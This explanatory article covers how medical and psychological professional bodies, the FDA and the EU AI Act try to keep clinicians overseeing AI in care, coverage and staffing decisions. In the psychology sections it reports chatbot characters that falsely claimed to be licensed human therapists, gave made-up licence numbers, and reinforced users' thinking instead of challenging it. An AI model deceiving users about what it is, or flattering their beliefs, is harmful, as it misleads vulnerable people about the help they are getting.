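# How medical and psychological professional bodies try to keep human judgement in charge of AI

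## How does AI that assists clinicians differ from AI that manages care?

Medical and psychological professional bodies, such as the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians in the United States, base their policies on artificial intelligence (AI) on the idea that software may inform a clinical decision but a qualified person should make it. The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" for AI that enhances human intelligence and does not replace it. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues, 2022), a paper by AMA staff, even introduces "AI" as short for "augmented intelligence". The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national doctors' associations, also prefers this term. One reason it gives is that the framing "enables more effective advocacy" with policymakers and regulators (WMA, 2025).

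Managing AI is AI whose output determines a patient's care or a clinician's work unless a person reverses it. AI that assists clinicians makes suggestions, which have no effect if a doctor ignores them. Managing AI takes three forms. Insurers use it to decide what they will pay for. Companies offer it to patients as a substitute for seeing a clinician. Hospitals and other employers use it to direct their clinicians' work, including how many patients each one looks after.

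### One patient, four systems

Ruth, an invented patient, is 79, lives in Utah and is recovering in a nursing facility after surgery for a broken hip. Her doctor's software reads her record and proposes a rehabilitation plan. The doctor can change the plan or never open it, and Ruth's care doesn't change until he signs the orders.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes a similar distinction. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision or recommend options, and must let that professional independently check the basis for the recommendation. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software may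 "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but may not replace or direct the clinician's judgement. In one of the agency's examples, which resembles Ruth's plan, a program drafts a treatment plan for people with cognitive impairment, and a clinician then reviews, revises and finalises it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against that program, but it would if the program also analysed brain scans.

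Ruth's insurer runs a different program. It compares her with earlier patients and predicts that she will be ready to go home on day 17, and the insurer ends payment for the facility on that day. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination. The insurer makes this decision, but if its staff simply follow the algorithm, the prediction determines the outcome in practice. Ruth's doctor may think she needs another week, but he cannot order the insurer to pay for it. The insurer's own reviewers can reverse the decision, and Ruth can appeal, first to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. The decision covers only payment, so Ruth is free to stay, but a patient who cannot afford the bill may have to leave.

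Once Ruth is home, her blood-pressure tablets run out and she asks a chatbot to renew the prescription. Utah has allowed a company called Doctronic to run such a service as a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits it to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances and any change of treatment. In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request and can refuse it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in that phase in August 2026. In the second phase, the company plans to check only 10% of cases. The chatbot would then be autonomous AI, which completes a clinical task without a clinician reviewing each case. Ruth's renewal would stand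 unless her case was in the sample or somebody else, perhaps a pharmacist, noticed a problem. The same software could therefore assist clinicians in the first phase and manage care in the second, depending on whether a clinician reviews every request.

Ruth never hears of the fourth system. During her stay in the facility, staffing software scored how much care each patient needed and assigned her nurse eleven patients for the shift. Management decided to use the software, and a nurse manager can override it. The nurse can object, but she usually has to work the assignment in the meantime. The software's output includes nothing about Ruth's treatment, but it affects how long she waits for someone to help her walk. The WMA also worries about the data that such systems collect on clinicians, from keystrokes to prescribing patterns, and opposes using that data to penalise clinicians or set unrealistic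 quotas.

### Who the human in the loop is

As a remedy, professional bodies usually propose a human in the loop, a person who must review an AI output, and can reject it, before it takes effect. Ethicists distinguish this from a looser arrangement, in which the human is "on the loop". *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the human in the loop as a participant and the human on the loop as a supervisor. For example, the doctor who signs Ruth's plan is in the loop, while a physician who checks one chatbot renewal in ten is on the loop.

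There is less agreement about which human should be in charge. Under the WMA's physician-in-the-loop principle, a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. The FDA's rules for decision support accept any licensed health professional, including nurses, pharmacists and psychologists. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human clinician in the loop as a "non-negotiable default" and proposes prohibiting autonomous therapeutic AI.

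The WMA's position is inconsistent. The same statement accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, provided that it remains under human accountability. But accountability does not guarantee review, because a physician can be accountable for a result she never saw. An AI that works independently does so without her reviewing each output, so the WMA has to give up either review or independence, and it does not say which.

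### The three billing classes

The AMA also has more exact terms than "augmented". It publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that US clinicians use to bill for their services. *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous class into three levels. The last column below applies the test of what happens if no physician acts.

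| Class | What the software produces | If no physician acts |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score and no conclusion | Nothing follows; a physician must interpret the data and report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, with no conclusion | Nothing follows; the score is one input to a decision |
| Autonomous, level I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Nothing follows; a physician must accept or reject it |
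| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation about to take effect, with a chance to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| Autonomous, level III | Treatment or another step in care that the software starts itself | The action continues |

To count as augmentative, software has to produce output that differs in kind from its inputs, so adding them up or averaging them is not enough. Its maker should show either that the output matches a measure already in clinical use or, if the measure is new, that it affects how clinicians manage patients.

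Software is called "autonomous" here if it reaches its conclusion without a physician's involvement, whatever happens to the conclusion afterwards. At level I, a physician still has to accept or reject each recommendation, so in the terms used above the software assists. The line between assisting and managing falls within the autonomous class, between levels I and II. Level III very nearly matches the definition of managing AI. It would include a program that adjusted a patient's insulin by itself and kept doing so until a physician stopped it.

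Physicians drew up this scheme with people from industry. People from the insurer CVS/Aetna and two medical technology makers, Digital Diagnostics and Philips, helped write *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022), which explains the thinking behind the original classes. The panel that runs the code set tightened the definitions in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the classes apart, especially assistive from augmentative. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021.

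The scheme has a large gap for AI that manages care, since it covers only software whose output helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It has no class for the program that ended Ruth's coverage or the one that set her nurse's workload, because neither is a medical service that anyone bills for.

### Two hard cases

A reviewer who signs 300 AI recommendations an hour is formally in the loop, because nothing takes effect without her signature, but she has only twelve seconds for each case. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a briefing for an AMA meeting on the physician's role, argues that "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee oversight. Oversight depends on whether the clinician has the time, information and authority to question the output, and many current systems do not consistently provide them. The FDA applies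 similar reasoning to urgent decisions. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth condition for exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA has emergencies in mind, but a long queue also reduces the time available for review.

Whether software assists or manages therefore depends on what the reviewer would have to read. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm that a renewal request matches the drug and dose on file, but it is not enough to read the record of a woman recovering from a hip fracture. If the software recommends that payment for her care stop, it is managing that care even if a reviewer signs the decision. A low rate of rejections proves little, since accurate software and an inattentive reviewer would both produce one. An employer could test reviewers by adding recommendations with known errors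 to the queue and counting how many they catch. More time would help, though perhaps not enough, because people also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

The other case is software that chooses which scans a radiologist sees. *Valuing diagnostic AI* proposes a billing scheme, modelled on the AMA's classes, that classifies AI used as a "preliminary filter or triage tool" as assistive because it offers no diagnosis. The paper's example is a program that highlights suspicious patches on a chest X-ray for the radiologist to review. The label fits that program because the radiologist still reads the X-ray.

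Now suppose the software sets aside the scans it scores as normal and nobody opens them. The radiologist decides on the scans that reach her, but the software has in effect reported "nothing wrong" on the rest, and no physician can reverse that because none knows there is anything to reverse. This use cannot be assistive even under the AMA's definition, which requires a physician to interpret the output. Software that only reorders the queue falls somewhere in between. The radiologist eventually reads every scan, so the software assists with the diagnosis, but it also determines how long each patient waits, and for a patient with a bleed in the brain the wait may matter more than the reading. The FDA can regulate all these versions because software that analyses medical images to help detect disease counts as a device.

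### Who can do what

A professional body can write a code of ethics, lobby, and draft model legislation for legislators to introduce as a bill, but it cannot make law. The AMA also has influence through the billing codes. Specialty societies, such as the American College of Radiology, do similar work for a single field and publish much of the detailed guidance that clinicians in that field follow.

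Licensing boards are public authorities that grant, limit and withdraw the right to practise a profession. They have much less power over software than over people, because software doesn't hold a licence. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The state's AI office, which can grant companies temporary relief from other rules, defended its vetting of the project and set up a joint working group with the board, and the pilot continued.

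That office gets its power from the state legislature, which has the widest powers of anyone on this list. Legislatures define each profession's scope of practice, meaning the acts its members may perform, and they can decide who must review an insurer's denial. Congress can override state law with federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption.

Crigger and colleagues point out that the FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device. That generally excludes software that an insurer uses to decide coverage or a hospital uses to plan shifts. The FDA does have authority over software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients, but it can choose not to use it. In the Utah case, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. For Ruth's nurse, the most useful organisation may be a union, which can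 bargain with an employer over workloads and write limits on staffing software into a contract, something the AMA does not do for its members.

The AMA had 320,699 members at the end of 2025, according to *2026 Constituent Society Delegate Apportionment* (Whyte, 2026). Its House of Delegates, a kind of parliament, sets its policy and meets twice a year, according to the AMA's *About the House of Delegates*. State and territorial medical associations hold 350 seats, roughly one for every thousand AMA members in the state, and national specialty societies hold another 350. Smaller delegations represent other groups, such as the federal medical services. So an AMA position on AI has usually passed a vote among physicians from every state and most specialties.

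Two other organisations matter for mental health care. The American Psychiatric Association represents psychiatrists, who are physicians and can prescribe drugs, and it holds nine seats in the AMA's House. The American Psychological Association represents psychologists, who are not physicians and cannot prescribe in most states. It has no seat in the House and makes its policy separately. Both are abbreviated APA, so a headline about "the APA's" position on chatbots could refer to either one.

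## What have doctors' organisations asked for?

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted its first policy on AI in 2018, when members mostly had medical devices and decision support in mind. The AMA promised to involve practising physicians in the design of AI, promote clinically validated tools and look into liability, but it did not ask for physician review.

A second policy, from 2019, dealt mainly with payment. The AMA wanted insurers to pay for clinical AI only if good evidence supported it and it complied with the law, including state rules on medical practice and licensing. It opposed requiring physicians to use AI in order to be licensed or paid. It also wanted the developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis and treatment to accept liability for the systems' failures, which assumes that some AI would work without physicians. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch,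 2026) reprints both policies in support of a stricter proposal, which went to the AMA's section for private practice in March 2026.

By May 2024 the FDA had let 882 AI devices onto the market, most of them for radiology. Chatbots had also arrived, and they generally fell outside the definition of a medical device. The American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a background report from November 2024, gives this as the reason the older policies were no longer enough. The AMA's board had approved a set of lobbying principles a year earlier and took a fuller version to the association's House of Delegates in June 2024.

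The proposal met resistance over what to tell patients. Some commenters feared that hospitals would have to disclose every algorithm in their record systems, including administrative ones. Others thought the proposal came close to requiring informed consent for AI, or that telling patients about AI would damage their trust in their doctors. The board narrowed disclosure to telling physicians or patients about AI that directly affects medical decisions at the point of care, and insisted that this was different from asking for consent. The House adopted the revised text in November 2024 as Policy H-480.931.

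The AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence", has caught on only in part. Tyroch's resolution opens with "artificial/augmented intelligence" and then calls for laws about "artificial intelligence". The reason may be practical, because a bill has to use words legislators recognise. Even the WMA concedes that many of the people it lobbies "default to the broader term AI".

### The rule on the qualified human

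H-480.931 has nine parts, on topics including cybersecurity and insurers, but its rule on human control is only four sentences long. Tyroch also reprints those sentences.

The rule begins by requiring that clinical decisions influenced by AI have "specified qualified human intervention points during the decision-making process". Because the points must be "specified", somebody has to fix them in advance, and it isn't enough that a physician may step in when something looks wrong. The AMA does not say who should fix them. A hospital, a software company or a specialty society could do it, though a company selling software on the time it saves would want as few points as possible. Specialty societies are the most likely candidates, because elsewhere in the policy the AMA gives them the job of setting standards for AI in their own fields. The intervention points must also come "during" the decision-making.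 A physician who checks a tenth of a chatbot's prescription renewals a week later has no part in the decisions, so the rule excludes that arrangement unless it counts as an exception.

The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician with the training "to independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI". The licence requirement excludes the nurses, pharmacists and psychologists whom the FDA accepts as reviewers of decision support. The training requirement also excludes many physicians. For example, a family doctor who uses software to check her diabetic patients' retinal photographs for eye disease usually can't read the photographs herself, so an ophthalmologist would have to be involved. There is a good reason to require reviewers who can do the task unaided, because they can notice the software's mistakes instead of judging only whether its answer looks plausible.

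The definition doesn't work for services that no human can provide. Suppose software finds a pattern in an ordinary electrocardiogram that predicts heart failure five years ahead, and no cardiologist can see the pattern. Nobody could provide that service without AI, so by this definition nobody is qualified to oversee it. The AMA could reply that the service is really "estimating the risk of heart failure", which cardiologists already do by other means. Cardiologists would then qualify, but they would be checking the software against their own rougher estimates. When the two disagreed, they would have no good way to tell whether the software had made a mistake or detected something they couldn't, and this will happen more often as AI improves.

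The AMA wants physicians to exercise judgement "earlier in the care plan" as the potential for harm rises. The AMA does not ask for longer reviews or more information as risk increases, so a reviewer with twelve seconds for each case can comply.

The end of the rule is weaker than the beginning. Intervention points are a "must", but the AMA says only that "with few exceptions, there generally should be" a qualified human in the loop who can override the AI. It neither lists the exceptions nor says who may grant them. Being able to override a program also doesn't require reviewing what it does. A physician who can switch off an insulin program has that ability even if she never looks at a dose.

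Some vagueness was probably unavoidable, since an absolute rule would have contradicted the autonomous classes in the AMA's own billing codes.

### A blood-pressure message and a stroke

In the first case, which is low-risk, a man of 50 with well-controlled blood pressure sends readings from home to his clinic's app. Software compares them with the target his doctor set and sends him a message to continue with the same dose. Any family doctor could do this unaided, so the clinic can easily find a qualified human, who may become involved late in the process because little can go wrong.

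It is unclear how late the physician's involvement can come. If she approves each message before it goes out, the clinic clearly complies but saves hardly any time. If she reads a weekly list of messages already sent, she reviews them after the decision, although one could argue that nothing has been decided while the dose stays the same. The clinic would most like her to see only the patients whose readings drift. That complies only if setting the target counts as an intervention point. It might, since a physician set it for this patient and can change it. But by that interpretation, she could set one target for a thousand patients and still be in the loop for all of them.

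In a high-risk case, a woman might arrive at a small rural hospital at three in the morning, unable to move her right arm. Software reads her brain scan, finds no bleeding and recommends a clot-dissolving drug. The drug may save her speech and movement, but it could kill her if the software has missed a bleed. The AMA's rule calls for a physician to be involved early, perhaps by reading the scan before seeing the software's answer.

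The doctor on duty has a licence, but if she can't rule out a subtle bleed on her own, she is not a qualified human. A stroke specialist on a video link would be. If none is available, the hospital can either wait while brain tissue dies or act on the software's reading and hope that this is one of the few exceptions. It would be odd for the exceptions to cover the most dangerous decisions. Yet such software has most to offer hospitals without specialists, and even Tyroch, who wants tighter limits on AI, credits it with helping rural physicians provide care "similar to that available in urban centers".

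### What the AMA added in 2026

The rule is now relevant to most physicians' work. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally, roughly double the share in 2023, according to *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the urgent care journal JUCM. Professional use would include both having AI write up notes and asking it for a diagnosis, and the AMA's rule matters much more for diagnosis.

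In June 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on clinical decision support. The policy, which mostly concerns what information physicians can see, has four parts, described by Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The AMA will promote transparency so that physicians know, for example, how strong the evidence for a recommendation is and where the data came from. It will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and validating that evidence. It will also encourage medical schools and other educators to teach the limits of these tools, and it will monitor best practice. In a report, one of the AMA's councils had raised concerns about opaque reasoning and about generative models that make things up.

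This addresses a weakness in the 2024 rule. If physicians learn that a recommendation to start a drug rests on a single small trial, they can check that evidence rather than just agree or disagree with the recommendation. But the AMA can promise only its own efforts, and developers can ignore the policy without breaking any rule.

Delegates also told the AMA to lobby for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including those for diagnosis and prescribing, to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". In its press release, the AMA described the principle behind the June policies as AI serving as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", which is stricter than what the delegates voted for. A program that adjusted a patient's insulin for a month on a physician's instructions, without her reviewing a single dose, would be both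 autonomous and at her direction. Tyroch's proposal would have gone further, with model legislation declaring that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. At the same meeting, delegates opposed AI as a substitute for physician review in insurers' coverage decisions and told the AMA to study how autonomous and semi-autonomous AI might be regulated and licensed.

In August the AMA published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that names five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians: to preserve trust through human connection, to demonstrate and promote clinical judgement, to lead the evolution of medical practice, to steward the responsible use of technology, and to advance the profession. The framework also states that "The objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." The AMA expects digital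 tools to redistribute work among physicians, other clinicians, patients and technology, with physicians helping to decide which tasks move. It also wants physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that oversight is not essential everywhere.

The framework is clearly compatible with the 2024 rule for work that involves no medical decision, such as booking appointments. Clinical notes are a partial exception, because H-480.931 requires a physician's consent and final review for any record that AI writes on her behalf. The two seem to conflict when software takes over a decision. If physicians conclude that software can safely adjust blood-pressure drugs by itself, the change seems welcome under the framework, but the 2024 rule calls for a qualified human in the loop for nearly every such decision.

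Under the AMA's definition, a qualified human must be able to do the task without AI, but physicians who hand a task over will gradually lose that ability, or never acquire it. After twenty years, there might be few people left who are qualified to supervise the software. The AMA partly anticipates this, since its fifth responsibility includes preserving "the independent clinical expertise required to exercise judgment", but it doesn't explain how physicians can stay good at work they no longer do.

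Both texts put physicians in charge, but of different things. The 2024 rule gives a physician control over the individual patient's decision, while the framework gives the profession a large say in which decisions need a physician at all. The 2024 rule is still AMA policy. The House reaffirmed it in 2025, and in June 2026 the delegates wanted autonomous tools to comply with existing AMA policy on AI. If the AMA acts on what it wrote in August, the "few exceptions" will have to grow in number and be written down.

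### How other doctors' organisations differ

The WMA adopted its current statement in October 2025. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations across Europe, starts from a different worry, that hospitals have been slow to take up AI. Much of its *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) is about how to speed this up. The British Medical Association (BMA), which is both a professional body and a trade union, published *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare* in the same year.

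| Organisation | Who oversees the AI? | Can a patient insist on a human? | Who answers for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | A physician who could do the work unaided, with few exceptions | A patient can ask for additional review by a licensed clinician | Developers, for failures of autonomous AI; physicians only if they had reason to know of a problem |
| WMA | A licensed physician, for every output | Yes, "where feasible" | The physician has final responsibility, but several parties share legal liability |
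| CPME | The doctor, who makes the final decision | No stated right, but patients should know about the AI and consent to it | The organisation that adopted the AI, perhaps with its developer |
| BMA | Doctors must be able to challenge the AI | Yes, patients can opt out | The law should make this clear and include developers |

The WMA has the strictest rule on how much a physician must review, and the AMA has the strictest on who may do the review. The WMA's wording allows any licensed physician to do it, so a dermatologist could sign off an AI reading of a brain scan. The WMA used broader wording at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, where it spoke jointly with organisations of dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists. It asked that AI support the relationship between patients and "health professionals" in general.

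CPME puts more weight on the doctor's freedom, saying that doctors should be able to disagree with an AI system, or decline to use one, without suffering for it. The AMA's 2019 policy has a similar protection, but only while standards and regulation are "in flux", so it could lapse once AI becomes part of ordinary good practice. CPME sets no such limit, but it reminds doctors that the patient's interests come first.

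The BMA has no rule on reviewing each output, and it writes of "decisions made by AI", which suggests that it expects AI to make some. It relies more on testing and on giving staff the time and training to question what they see. One of its examples is a Google system for detecting retinal disease, which matched specialists during development but struggled in Thai hospitals. Staff there hurriedly photographed dozens of patients in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, so patients had to book again. A physician reviewing the system's outputs could not have fixed this, because the system rejected the images before producing anything to review.

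The BMA goes furthest on the right to a human decision. It says patients should be able to choose whether AI is used in their care, and to dispute its recommendations. The WMA would let patients ask for a "human-only assessment" where feasible. Where AI is so embedded in a hospital that refusal is impossible, the WMA asks instead that the patient's data stay anonymous and untraceable. That protects the patient's privacy but doesn't give her the human assessment she wanted, and it is hard to see how a hospital could treat her using data that nobody can trace to her. The AMA offers only a review by a "licensed clinician" after the AI has produced its result. Because it doesn't specify a "physician" here, the reviewer needn't meet the AMA's own definition of a qualified human.

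None of the four addresses what a human alternative would cost or how long a patient might wait for it. In a hospital with one radiologist and a queue of several weeks, patients who opt out may be seen later.

The organisations are least consistent about blame. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment "must always lie with the physician", but also that legal liability should not fall on a single party by default. These positions are compatible if the first is about ethics and the second about law, although a patient's lawyer could still cite the first in court. CPME wants doctors to be responsible for the final decision but not liable for "the default of the machine". It supports strict liability, under which an injured patient does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. When a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, however, the doctor's decision repeats the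 machine's error, and CPME does not explain how to separate the two.

Existing law gives doctors little help with liability for AI. The BMA explains that a doctor owes patients reasonable care, an employer can be liable for its staff, and software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. Pulse reported a warning from Annabelle Painter, a trainee family doctor and digital health fellow at Imperial College, that GPs could be "the ones that hold the can" when AI gets a decision wrong.

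CPME argues for limiting doctors' liability on the grounds that individual users often cannot detect the limits and biases behind an AI system's output. That is a fair reason not to blame doctors, but it is also a reason to doubt that their review protects patients, since they can't correct errors they have no means of seeing. Doctors' organisations want their members to have final authority and less of the liability, and a stronger argument for reducing liability weakens the argument for giving doctors final authority. The organisations could resolve this conflict by arguing that doctors catch some kinds of error and not others, which is probably true. They would then need to say which kinds and assign responsibility accordingly, which they have not yet done.

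### The European Union's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is law, unlike anything a professional body can adopt. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in many medical devices. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

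The Act, as published on activemind.legal, requires developers to enable those people to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. INNOQ's *Article 14*, a plain-language summary, adds that overseers must be able to intervene and override the system.

This demand is weaker than the WMA's in two ways. The Act refers to "natural persons", so the overseer need not be a physician, and Article 14 requires developers to make oversight possible but does not require anyone to review each output. But Article 14 does cover what the overseer must be able to understand, which the AMA's qualified-human rule leaves out. The BP clinic's weekly list might well satisfy Article 14 if the software clearly showed the doctor where it was likely to go wrong.

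Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on developers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Hospital staffing is one example of context. A developer can warn radiologists not to trust its software too much, but it cannot control how many scans the hospital gives them to read in a shift.

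The duty does not yet apply to most medical AI. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, and the law firm Cobalt lists medical devices among those products. They will apply to other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027.

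While the amendments were under negotiation, European doctors lobbied to keep medical devices within the Act. CPME (2026) argued that regulators could include the Act's requirements in the safety assessment devices already undergo, and signed an open letter with HOPE, a European hospital federation. Later that month, CPME asked for tailored rules on generative AI, including human oversight, because the same prompt may produce different results.

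The delay came partly from missing technical standards, which give developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records that they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

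## What have psychologists' and psychiatrists' organisations asked for?

Doctors' organisations have mostly written rules for AI that a clinician uses or a hospital buys. Psychologists and psychiatrists use such AI too, but many of the people they worry about talk to a chatbot about their mental health on their own. No clinician takes part in those conversations, so a professional body can't ask for one to stay involved.

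Stanford HAI, an AI institute, cites a survey in which 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for mental health purposes. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) puts the figure among US adolescents and young adults at 19.2% in late 2025, and most of those users had told nobody. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would occupy about 5,000 full-time reviewers, so human review of the most dangerous conversations is at least imaginable, though reviewing everything that users type is not.

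### Chatbots that pose as therapists

The American Psychological Association began with the most blatant cases, such as the "therapist" and "psychologist" characters on Character.AI, an app where users create fictional characters and chat with them. Wright (2025), testifying to the US House of Representatives for the association, said that one "psychologist" had been used in more than 4.9 million chats.

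In December 2024 Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, after two lawsuits over harm to minors who had used Character.AI. He asked for an investigation, arguing that chatbots posing as licensed professionals were a deceptive practice. Character.AI replied that every chat carried a notice that the character was not a real person, with an extra warning for characters with names like "therapist". Dupré, in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*, describes trying one of these characters, which claimed to be a human being with a licence and a Harvard degree.

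Evans took the complaint to an FTC panel in February 2025. By then he was also objecting that the chatbots reinforced a user's thinking instead of challenging it, which could lead vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, according to The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). The American Psychological Association also urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission to investigate. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). The psychologists' letter may have helped prompt the inquiry, but a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America had also complained to the FTC, and to the attorney general and mental health licensing boards of every state, about characters that gave out made-up licence numbers.

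Deception was a shrewd choice of argument because the FTC can act on it without deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device or whether software can practise psychology. But the argument works only against chatbots that give false information about themselves, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that truthfully tells a user it is software and then discusses his suicidal thoughts with him for three hours.

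### What the American Psychological Association wants from psychologists, companies and Congress

In June 2025 the American Psychological Association published *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology*, which its advisory committee on mental health technology drafted. Under the guidance, psychologists who use or develop AI should tell patients about it and obtain informed consent, look for bias, protect data, check that outputs are accurate, keep a human overseeing the tool and accept responsibility for the result. A revision of the profession's ethics code, now under way, may add to this. The guidance protects patients whose psychologists use AI to write up sessions, but not people who have no psychologist.

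The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, published in November 2025, covers only consumer products, not clinicians' tools. It has eight recommendations. The first is not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, although they may be suitable as a supplement to professional treatment. Most of the others include demands on developers and legislators.

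Developers should keep reminding users that they are talking to an AI, prompt them to take breaks, make chatbots less human-like and less likely to agree with users, and interrupt harmful conversations. They should give users in crisis a direct route to human help. Wellness and mental health products should pass an independent audit of safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release. After release, people should keep auditing a representative sample of conversations, which the American Psychological Association calls "the only scalable way to monitor systemic risks". This puts a human "on the loop", monitoring the system without approving each response. The AMA's rule would generally not allow this for a medical decision, but a sample is about the most that people could check of chatbot conversations.

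The American Psychological Association wants developers to limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't come to feel they are in a continuous relationship. But it also lists understanding the user's history among the qualifications chatbots lack. A chatbot that forgets last month's conversation about an overdose will be less likely to encourage dependence, but worse at recognising danger. The limit makes sense if the aim is to stop chatbots from resembling therapists, though it could make them less safe for people who will use them as therapists anyway.

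Legislators should make it illegal for a chatbot to pose as a licensed professional, which the AMA also asked Congress to do in April 2026. They should require independent testing of any AI that children can use before it is released, make the most protective privacy settings the default, and ban the sale of health data that chatbots collect. They should also fill the gaps in the FDA's oversight, possibly with a new body. The most far-reaching demand is for standards for each type of tool "regardless of intent". At present a company can avoid the device rules by calling its product a wellness app and making no medical claims. Standards based on how people use a product would apply to ChatGPT.

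Two months before the advisory, the American Psychological Association had asked Congress for something stricter. Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, told a Senate subcommittee that in high-stakes uses, including mental health, "a qualified human must remain in the loop". Unlike the AMA, he didn't define a qualified human, and he didn't say whether a teenager's late-night conversation with a general-purpose chatbot counts as a mental health use. If it does, a company would have to put a professional in the conversation or have the chatbot refuse to continue it. Prinstein also repeated a demand, from an earlier 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents, that companies share a young person's data only if that person actively agrees. Wright offered the House a more workable model for human oversight, the "digital therapeutic". This is software for conditions such as insomnia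 that the FDA regulates as a device and that patients can get only through a licensed provider.

By June 2026 the American Psychological Association was also advising people on how to use chatbots. Its new guide recommends checking any mental health information with a health care practitioner, asking for strategies backed by research, telling the chatbot to challenge one's thinking, and limiting use so that it doesn't displace sleep or time with other people. This is sensible, but it leaves the user to review the chatbot's answers, and the user may be depressed or delusional and is probably the person least able to do it.

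The guide came out with a survey of 1,242 psychologists, described in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated, 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, 36% had seen a patient become dependent and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions develop. A psychologist counts towards the 15% even if only one of forty patients became deluded, so the share of patients harmed could be far smaller. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been keener to answer. Still, 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available.

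### The American Psychiatric Association

The American Psychiatric Association's policy resembles the AMA's, down to the term "augmented intelligence". The association approved its main text, the *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, in March 2024. It asks that AI augment treatment and not replace clinicians, that patients know when AI is driving clinical decisions, and that health information stay protected. It also wants people who have experienced mental illness to help design the systems.

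The American Psychiatric Association also wants every AI system used in health care to carry a label showing practitioners whether its risk to patients is minimal, medium, high or unacceptable. Its statement lists chatbots, automated diagnosis and automated coverage decisions among uses that may carry "high or unacceptable" risk. The difference matters because a clinician might use a high-risk product with precautions but presumably shouldn't use an unacceptable one at all. The association doesn't say which label chatbots should get or who should decide. Because the labels are for practitioners, they would do little to help someone choosing an app on their own.

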